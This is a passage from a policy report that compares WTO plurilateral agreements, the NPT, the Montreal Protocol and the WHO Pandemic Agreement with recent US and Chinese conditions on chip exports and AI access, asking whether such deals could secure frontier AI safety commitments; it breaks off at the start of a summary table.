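The Trade in Services Agreement (TiSA) failed too, although every party had chosen to take part. Twenty-three parties, counting the European Union as one, began talks in 2013. China asked to join but the group didn't admit it, and India and Brazil stayed out. The parties still disagreed about data flows when Donald Trump won the 2016 US election. They suspended the talks soon afterwards and never resumed them.

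A more modest agreement on services succeeded. In December 2021, 67 WTO members finished rules on domestic regulation, which make it easier to apply for licences and professional qualifications and make the procedures more transparent. Each participant added the rules to its own list of WTO services commitments, so the group didn't need a new treaty. India and South Africa objected at first but later let the process continue. The first commitments took effect in 2024.

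The whole membership adopted the fisheries agreement, but members split the subject in two. In June 2022 they banned subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing already depleted stocks, and for fishing on unregulated parts of the high seas. They left the harder question, subsidies that help fleets grow too large, for a second stage. The first stage took effect in September 2025, after two-thirds of members had ratified it. It will lapse four years after that date unless members agree on comprehensive rules or decide to keep it. This gives governments that value the first stage a reason to finish the second, but those that dislike the second can threaten to let the first lapse. Full talks will restart in 2027, and subsidies for distant-water fleets could be a major issue, according to *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) on Trade β Blog, which is run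 by the former WTO official Peter Ungphakorn.

| Subject | Date | Members taking part | Notable absentees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs procedures (TFA) | Agreed 2013 | 162 | None of the large traders | In force as WTO law |
| Information technology tariffs | Agreed 1996, expanded 2015 | More than 80, and more than 50 in the expansion | India, from the expansion | In force through members' own tariff commitments |
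| Services regulation | Agreed 2021 | About 70 | India, South Africa | In force through members' own services commitments |
| Fisheries subsidies, first stage | Agreed 2022 | More than two-thirds of members | India, when it took effect | In force as WTO law, but could lapse in 2029 |
| Investment facilitation | Text finished by 2024 | 131 | United States, India | Outside WTO law |
| E-commerce | Text finished in 2024 | 67 | United States, India, Brazil | Outside WTO law, with disputed interim arrangements |
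| Environmental goods | Talks 2014–16 | 46 | India, Brazil | Failed |
| Services trade (TiSA) | Talks 2013–16 | 23 parties, with the EU as one | China, India, Brazil | Suspended |

### The fight over WTO law

A group of WTO members can offer better terms to all members without anyone's permission, as the technology and services groups did. A group that wants a separate agreement within WTO law must get it added to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which lists agreements that bind only the members that accept them. This requires consensus among all 166 members, including those that don't want to join.

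India has used this veto against the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which is fairly modest. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal explain in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (St. Martin News Network) that it makes procedures for foreign investors simpler and more transparent, but doesn't cover market access, investment protection or lawsuits by investors against states.

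By the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, South Africa and Türkiye had withdrawn their objections to the agreement, leaving India as the only opponent. Mozambique, on behalf of the African Group, and Cameroon pleaded with India to let it through because it might bring investment to Africa, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group often critical of the WTO. India refused, arguing that members should first agree on safeguards for all plurilateral agreements, as India Shipping News' *The 14th Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026* (2026) reported.

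The conference produced no ministerial declaration and no agreement on WTO reform or agriculture. Members also failed to renew a moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions such as software downloads. The United States wanted a permanent or very long extension, while Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). IISD, a Canadian research institute, found that disagreements over digital trade blocked progress on other major issues. Members had stopped negotiating under a single undertaking years earlier, but a dispute on one subject could still hold up the rest.

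The e-commerce group tried to get around the veto. Its 67 participants announced interim arrangements for applying their agreement among themselves, and the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to receive their ratifications. At a meeting in July, India asked what legal basis the arrangements had without consensus. Pakistan objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions, though not to the agreement's contents, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States and Brazil, which normally support plurilateral work, also questioned the agreement's status. In October, the United States argued that Okonjo-Iweala had no authority to receive the ratifications, and the EU defended her, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports. The participants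 can still apply the agreement among themselves, but they may not be able to rely on WTO staff or the WTO's dispute system.

India has softened its position somewhat. In September 2026 it proposed principles for the safeguards it wants, after a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies endorsed finding ways to bring plurilateral agreements into WTO law. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India's position has really changed. India's proposal left the safeguards themselves for later negotiation, and it is unclear whether India would accept them before members agree on a complete package of WTO reforms. If it wouldn't, the investment agreement, which 131 members already support, would again have to wait for a large and difficult package.

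### The objection about leverage

India objects partly because it would lose the leverage over farm reform that Wilkinson describes, but it also worries about the content of future rules. *India's WTO Paradox* (Mehta, 2026) traces its resistance to a fear of unequal legal commitments and of losing the special treatment that WTO rules give developing countries. In October 2026, India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, rejected any plan to make most-favoured-nation treatment conditional on obligations that only some members had chosen (webindia123, *India cannot support making MFN conditional on obligations*, 2026). His concern has some basis, because the United States wants to reform the most-favoured-nation principle. A country that stays out of a "voluntary" agreement might lose trading rights it already has.

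Advocates of open plurilateral agreements, such as the economist Bernard Hoekman and the legal scholar Charles Sabel, answer that the agreements can include protections for outsiders. Any country that meets the standards should be able to join later, participants should help poorer countries do so, and outsiders should keep their existing rights. Hoekman and Sabel also think that officials who regulate the same subject often need to learn from one another more than to trade concessions. Their answer addresses the fear of exclusion well but the loss of leverage less well, because being able to join an e-commerce agreement doesn't help a country that wants lower farm subsidies.

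Mehta argues that India's position is inconsistent. India has already adopted many of the reforms in the investment agreement, and it signs trade deals with individual partners that cover investment and digital trade. Those deals may be less inconsistent than they look, since India can control the terms when it negotiates with one partner at a time.

India also can't claim to speak for developing countries as a whole. Of the investment agreement's 131 supporters, 94 are developing economies, including 29 of the least-developed countries. Wilkinson had expected in 2017 that very few developing countries would join plurilateral agreements on subjects that interested rich countries. China led the effort, and the United States stayed out. In Cancún in 2003, many developing countries had refused to negotiate on investment as part of the Doha package. The later agreement requires less, so separating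 investment from the package may not be why they changed their minds.

Even some participants remain uneasy. Two-thirds of the African, Caribbean and Pacific group's members support the investment agreement, yet the group said nothing positive about plurilaterals in its comments on WTO reform, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). A government can support one agreement and still fear that a series of them would weaken its bargaining power.

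### What was left behind

The record on agriculture gives that fear some support. Members have agreed on very little apart from a few decisions in Bali in 2013 and Nairobi in 2015. The most important, made in Nairobi, was to end farm export subsidies, which the EU had by then largely stopped paying. Members reached no farm agreement at the conferences of 2017, 2022 and 2024, or in Yaoundé. Kanth (2024), in *Doha agriculture talks stymied after single undertaking dropped*, quotes a WTO workshop note that listed three causes of the stalemate, including the difficulty of finding trade-offs without the single undertaking. A former trade envoy told Kanth that the United States and other rich countries blocked progress on agriculture once they had the TFA.

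However, ten years of negotiating under the single undertaking had not produced a farm agreement either. Developing countries probably lost some leverage when negotiators split the agenda, but that leverage had not been enough to get them what they wanted. They also gained a customs agreement that many of them valued.

Governments mostly had limited differences on the subjects that passed. Customs reform helps the country that carries it out, and clearer licensing rules require little sacrifice. Tariffs on technology were harder, but the main traders all had something to gain from abolishing them. Members also chose these subjects because they looked achievable, so their success is weak evidence of how a harder subject would do alone. Domestic farm subsidies, food stocks and subsidies for large fishing fleets were left over because some powerful governments would have had to give up a great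 deal for little in return. Common methods for testing AI models look more like customs reform, while a limit on frontier training would be closer to a cut in farm subsidies.

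## Have other treaties traded technology or benefits for restraint?

In trade agreements, countries mostly exchange access to each other's markets. Providing chips in return for safety commitments would be a different kind of exchange, and its closest precedents are treaties on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and pandemics.

### Reactors in return for inspections

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused. One explanation is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI.

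President Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious programme, Atoms for Peace, in December 1953. The United States gave research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to inspect it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, makes this exchange legally binding. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear material to IAEA inspectors. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five recognised nuclear powers.

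About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but few seem to have joined to get reactors. Until 1992, the main suppliers would generally sell nuclear items to a country outside the treaty if inspectors could monitor those items, even if its other facilities stayed closed to inspection. The suppliers then adopted a stricter rule, but in 2008 they exempted India, which has never joined the treaty. Access to nuclear technology therefore depended only weakly on membership. Many members had no realistic prospect of building a bomb anyway, and others relied on American protection.

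The superpowers did not need each other's reactors and had their own reason to sign the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when both were vulnerable to attack and wanted to stop weapons spreading further.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have restrained its members. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) found that states that ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that states with no interest in weapons are more likely to ratify. The estimate covers the whole treaty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Article IV, which covers access to peaceful nuclear technology.

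Most states without weapons kept their side of the bargain, but some did not. India built its 1974 nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as NPT members. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. Many developing countries complain that suppliers restrict technology they are entitled to and that the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

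### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is the best-known evidence that the nuclear bargain partly defeated its own purpose. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced military threats. Even seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the odds.

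Fuhrmann argues that civilian aid leaves a country with trained people and equipment that make a bomb cheaper to build. If the country's leaders feel threatened years later, they are more tempted to build one. If he is right, a supplier can't remove the risk by screening for bad intentions, because the recipient may have had no plan to build a bomb when it accepted the aid.

Critics replied that governments pursue weapons because they feel insecure, regardless of the help they have received. A government that already wanted a bomb might also seek civilian aid as a cover, which would produce the same correlation. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, argued that what matters is sensitive assistance: help with bomb design, weapons-grade material, or plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) partly supports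 his view. It found that countries that received IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons.

Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the link between nuclear power programmes and proliferation is overstated. He agreed that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but thought it also has political effects that discourage proliferation. Other governments are more likely to notice a weapons effort alongside a power programme, and the country has more to lose from sanctions.

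Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they studied different things. Many of the agreements Fuhrmann studied covered training and research, which a country keeps after its supplier leaves, whereas a power station may need foreign fuel for decades. Weapons programmes are also so rare that even if aid multiplied the risk several times, most recipients would never start one. The danger from sensitive assistance seems well established. Fuhrmann's finding is a reason for caution about ordinary civilian aid, but it rests on a small number of weapons programmes.

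### Payments and trade bans for the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, ratified it.

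The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave developing countries that used little of them ten extra years to comply. Members agreed to ban CFC imports from countries that stayed out, and later banned CFC exports to them and imports of products containing CFCs from them. They also considered banning goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided this was impractical. In 1990 they added a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes. Developing and rich countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

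These inducements seem to have worked on different countries. The largest early consumers needed neither payments nor threats. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country took part. With the protocol, the agency put the benefits at about $3.6 trillion. Substitutes were also within reach, and the US company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell them. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in a 1997 study that many countries had already cut their emissions before the protocol required it, and concluded that the treaty largely recorded cuts those countries were willing to make anyway.

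The trade threat seems to have mattered most to exporters. South Korea, which sold refrigerators and cars abroad, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join a UN treaty and got nothing from the fund, but it followed the rules to protect its exports. Cheaper substitutes made that decision easier, so even Taiwan's compliance can't be attributed to the threat alone.

China and India provide the best evidence that payment helped bring countries into the treaty. Both had huge home markets and could make their own CFCs, and both stayed out in 1987 despite the grace period and the trade rules, demanding money and technology. When governments created the fund, they set its budget at $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By then substitutes were improving and the trade bans were coming into force,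 so the fund wasn't the only reason to join. But the sequence suggests that the promised money made a difference, and that the threat of trade bans alone would have been slow to persuade them.

Both sides largely kept their commitments. The fund has approved more than $4 billion of projects, every UN member has ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. The developing countries' commitments depended partly on the donors' commitments. Under a 1990 amendment, developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" effective funding and technology transfer. This resembles the later arrangement for customs reform, except that the protocol's donors contribute regularly to a standing fund.

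The treaty also had failures. Russia missed the 1996 deadline, and donors eventually paid its factories to close. Some Indian companies complained that the owners of substitute technology would not license it on reasonable terms. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Those emissions fell again after the discovery. Air sampling stations had detected the cheating without anyone's permission, which made it much easier to catch than a secret training run would be.

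### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The World Health Organization (WHO) is trying to trade vaccines for early access to dangerous pathogens. Scientists need samples and genetic sequences quickly to develop vaccines, but a country that supplies them may have to wait until richer customers have bought their doses. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples for this reason in 2007. In 2011, WHO members agreed on an influenza framework under which vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts promising something in return, such as a share of their production in a pandemic.

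The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend that bargain to other pathogens. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their production in a pandemic, donating at least half of that and offering the rest at affordable prices. In return, countries would share pathogens and their genetic sequences, which the agreement places "on an equal footing" with these benefits.

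Most of the agreement covers matters outside Article 12, including disease surveillance, laboratory safety and local production. These parts are closer to frontier safety commitments than Article 12 is, and they could operate without it. But negotiators were working under the same all-or-nothing rule as the trade rounds, according to a WHO draft from May 2024, and they missed their deadline that month.

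A year later, negotiators got the text through by leaving the hardest details, the rules of the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, to an annex. The World Health Assembly adopted the pandemic agreement on May 20, 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States had left the negotiations in January.

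However, the postponement also delays the rest of the agreement. Under Article 31, countries can sign it only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and the adopting resolution, WHO (2025), repeats this condition. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Every part of the PABS system must also start operating at the same time, so countries can't begin with pathogen sharing and settle the terms for vaccines later.

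The resolution asked for a finished annex by May 2026. On May 1, WHO (2026) announced that negotiators needed more time and confirmed that countries could not sign or ratify the agreement until the annex was finished. The Assembly then extended the talks to May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if they finished early (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). A ninth round ended without agreement on November 13, 2026, and the target remains May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports considerable progress on both access and benefits, with three more rounds planned by March.

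The delay is already long by WHO's standards. Its tobacco convention, the only earlier treaty of this kind, was adopted in 2003 and took effect in 2005, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). That took 21 months and 40 ratifications. The Pandemic Agreement has gone more than 18 months without a signature. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and countries then ratify the agreement as quickly as they did the tobacco convention, it will take effect in early 2029.

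Much of the dispute is about when a manufacturer must commit itself. Developing countries want a binding contract as soon as a company gets a sample or sequence. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for Third World Network, blames much of the delay on rich countries' reluctance to accept this. The African Group argued that waiting until companies have made and patented a product would be "procrastination". Pakistan objected to a compromise with parallel open and closed systems because it thought manufacturers could get what they needed without owing anything. Rich countries say they want fairer access too, but Norway, for example, also wants to protect research and development.

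African countries have proposed a "federated model" to keep their leverage, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Samples and data would stay with countries or regions. Before using either, a manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement there and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. A frontier state that rents out computing power instead of exporting chips would keep control in a similar way.

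Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that controlling access gives developing countries much leverage. Companies can often get the same pathogen from another country, and tracing which sequence led to which vaccine may be impractical. Love, who works for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, would impose the duty to share when a company seeks approval to sell its product, because governments can reliably block the sale. Pakistan replies that finding a sequence somewhere isn't the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Even if that's true, a company that can find the sequence elsewhere has less reason to agree to a deal quickly.

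The Pandemic Agreement is better evidence against making everything else wait for a postponed decision on benefits than against postponing the decision itself. In June 2024, WHO members also revised the International Health Regulations, their existing rules on outbreaks. Those revisions did not depend on the annex, and they took effect in September 2025 for most countries. They were also less contentious, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

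Dropping Article 31's condition might not have worked either. Developing countries had little reason to adopt new surveillance duties in 2025 if the vaccines could be delayed indefinitely, and India's experience with customs reform and food stocks shows why they would worry. The postponement still secured an agreed text, including the 20 percent target, and several governments now oppose attempts to reopen it.

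### How AI compares

| | Can suppliers withhold the benefit? | Can recipients turn it to harm? | Whose participation matters most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes before delivery, but knowledge and reactors stay | Yes | Every state that might build a bomb |
| Ozone protection | Yes, both money and market access | Hardly | Large producers and consumers of CFCs |
| Pathogens and vaccines | Vaccines yes, sequences hardly | Pathogens yes, vaccines hardly | Any country with an outbreak, and a few vaccine makers |
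| AI | Advanced chips and hosted models mostly, downloadable models no | Yes | The United States and China now, perhaps more later |

Advanced chips are easier to withhold than pathogen sequences, though some are smuggled. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, which would be roughly 5,000 chips at 2025 prices. Downloadable models are more like sequences, because nobody can effectively take one back from a country that breaks a promise.

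In their potential for harm, chips are far more like reactors than ozone-friendly refrigerators. The Multilateral Fund could pay generously because a country that took the money and cheated gained little extra ability to damage the ozone layer. But a country that cheated after receiving a large cluster of chips might gain exactly the ability the agreement was meant to limit. Cash, subsidised applications or supervised computing time would be closer to the Montreal model, although some recipients would value them less than chips.

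Few countries matter at the AI frontier. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. Their combined share is larger than the two-thirds of CFC consumption that the Montreal Protocol required to take effect. The protocol's drafters could start with the big consumers and pay China and India to join later. An AI agreement could follow the same order if the two frontier states wanted limits.

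The ozone comparison is weakest on motives. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, and industry could sell a substitute. An American pause on frontier AI would help only until a Chinese company caught up, and nobody sells a safe substitute for the most capable models. The superpowers' position before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer match, since each wanted restraint mainly if the other accepted it too.

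A pandemic treaty needs wide membership from the start because an outbreak can begin anywhere. An agreement on today's frontier models could start with fewer countries, so its drafters would have much less reason to accept a condition like the pandemic treaty's Article 31, which stops any country from signing until nearly 200 governments have agreed how to share the benefits. But if training costs keep falling, more countries will be able to build dangerous systems, and an agreement will need to offer them something, as the NPT did.

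## What have governments already asked in return for chips and AI access?

Since January 2025, the United States has asked foreign buyers of its chips to guard them against theft and resale, avoid Chinese suppliers and invest in American data centres. In one case it has also asked for a share of the sale price. China has founded an organization that offers AI training and technology to developing countries. Hardly any of the conditions concern how anyone builds or tests the most capable models.

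### The diffusion rule

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued an export regulation called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), were in the middle tier and could buy only a limited number.

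The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", a score based on how fast and how precisely a chip calculates. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million points' worth of chips by the end of 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 points each. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the limit. A government could double its country's limit by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export control, technology security and clean energy policies with American ones.

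Companies could get more chips by becoming "verified end users". A verified company based in the middle tier could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years. In return, it had to meet US government standards for cyber and physical security, screen its staff, limit its dependence on suppliers from hostile countries and report to the Commerce Department, which could revoke the company's status. Verified American cloud companies could build abroad, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

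One part of the rule did concern frontier models. To keep their weights from rivals, it required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those not released for download) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule didn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a middle-tier country could have trained a model above the threshold without exceeding even the basic chip limit. At 40 percent of their top speed, 50,000 H100s in one cluster perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁶ in about two months.

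On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Many of those countries had complained. The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier, even though the EU is a single market. Nvidia had also opposed the rule, arguing that it would push buyers towards Chinese technology.

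### The Gulf agreements

Two days after the announcement, President Trump unveiled an AI partnership with the UAE during a visit there. The plans included a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, and a preliminary understanding reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. According to the White House, the UAE promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to prevent US technology from being resold or transferred to unauthorised users. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

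Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Because exports need licences, the US government can stop approving new licences if it is unhappy with either country, but it has much less control over chips that have already arrived.

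An earlier deal came closer to including a safety condition. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In consultation with both governments, the two companies drew up and signed a binding agreement to follow best practices for secure, trusted and responsible AI development. That could cover testing dangerous models, but the main American worry at the time was G42's links with China.

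The lack of a clear safety condition matters most for the Abu Dhabi campus because it may eventually be large enough for frontier training, though much of it will serve American companies running models for customers. Belfield's projection for a frontier training run in 2030 also assumed a 5-gigawatt data centre.

### Selling the whole stack

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the order, groups of US companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, cybersecurity and applications for a particular country or region, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, offered the American technology stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

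The order requires little of a buyer beyond buying American technology and obeying export controls. Packages must include measures to secure the models, but this means protecting them from attackers. The programme resembles ordinary export promotion, in which a government helps its companies win customers before a competitor does and so has a reason to keep its conditions light.

The US has also set conditions for chip sales to China, the other frontier state. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, after previously refusing them almost automatically. A seller had to show that American customers had enough supply, and it could ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it sold in the US. The Chinese buyer had to check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent American laboratory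 had to test the chips, but only to confirm their technical performance. The US government would also collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips' value.

China is one of the two countries whose restraint matters most, and its AI companies wanted chips. The United States used them to obtain revenue and protect its own supply, but did not ask China to limit or test its models. A safety bargain may not have been available, since Chinese customs officials initially blocked the H200, which suggests that Beijing would not have given up much for it.

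In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent through the cloud. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China and other rivals much as it can block arms sales. Neither bill would make a buyer's access depend on how safely it develops AI.

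### A coalition to protect the supply chain

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the largest American effort to organise other governments around AI hardware. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, calls "trustworthy systems" essential to the members' security and prosperity. Much of the emphasis is on who supplies the technology. The version reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* refers to Trump's call for alliances that promote "trusted technology".

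Pax Silica has grown quickly. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group, and notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. At its summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a broader declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

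A smaller group went further on November 15, 2026, with the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Early reports named eight US partners. 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* ("US signs 'AI supply chain protection' agreement with allies to check China"), citing the Financial Times, listed them as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the UAE. The State Department's list also includes Singapore, for a total of nine. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and other European countries to sign the following week.

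The declaration covers sensitive technology and infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which reports on the State Department's release. The technology includes software, materials, components and know-how that could give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories promise to enforce their national protections more strongly, reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and address economic coercion and trade practices that distort competition.

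They also plan five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption across the economy, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The security group could discuss dangerous models, but the declaration is mainly concerned with theft, disruption and hostile control. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an effort against the "unauthorised transfer or misuse" of technology. Misuse could cover a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon, but not a model that behaves dangerously by itself. The group on pro-innovation policy could make safety rules harder to adopt if its members treat regulation of frontier developers as an obstacle to innovation.

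In return, members get closer cooperation and a general assurance about access to emerging technologies. The declaration does not guarantee members any quantity of chips, and it imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. It is also unclear how much money will follow. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much the department had committed or spent.

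The most practical project so far is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would begin in Panama. It would attach cryptographic proof to shipments, use AI to flag risky ones and speed qualifying cargo through customs. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it in August, although Bureaucracy Times reported that the public funding notice listed the programme's estimated total as $0. If the system works, it could make smuggling harder. That would also help enforce a safety agreement that relied on withholding chips, although that is not its sponsors' purpose.

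The San Francisco Declaration doesn't name China, but China has taken it as hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the supply chain.

### China's offer

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The foreign-policy magazine India's World reports that the signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, South Africa and Kenya, but no Western state.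 Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed in the last two days of July, bringing the total to 37.

WAICO's founding agreement commits it to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, gives a fuller list of its tasks, which are to widen access to AI technology and services, promote safe and ethical AI, harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source development. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils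 WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

None of these descriptions mentions a duty to test models, report large training runs or limit development. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, finds that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of spreading AI capabilities to states that lack them. On that view, a country is unsafe if others monopolise AI, so giving it more access is itself a safety measure. Most proposals for conditional access start from the opposite worry, that spreading AI too freely makes everyone less safe. WAICO's work on common standards could eventually include safety tests, but its members would first have to agree to them.

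The benefits are also modest so far. The clearest is 5,000 training places for developing countries, mentioned by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing. If only WAICO's members received them, each member except China would get about 140. CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly gathers projects that China was already running with individual countries. It adds that the prospect of more benefits may still attract governments, partly because US policy has been confusing. It cites, for example, a brief US requirement for export licences covering foreign access to Anthropic's models.

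Even if WAICO adopted a safety duty, China would struggle to enforce it through open-source technology, because it couldn't withhold a downloadable model from a member that broke the rules. Training places, hosted services and subsidised data centres would give China more control.

A country can join both WAICO and Pax Silica. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan was a founding member of WAICO and that its president spoke warmly of China's leadership at the launch. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica. A recipient state that can take part in both has little reason to accept a demanding condition from either, unless one offers something the other can't.

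### Is any of this about frontier safety?

| Arrangement | What is given | What is asked | Who can revoke it | Any condition on frontier safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
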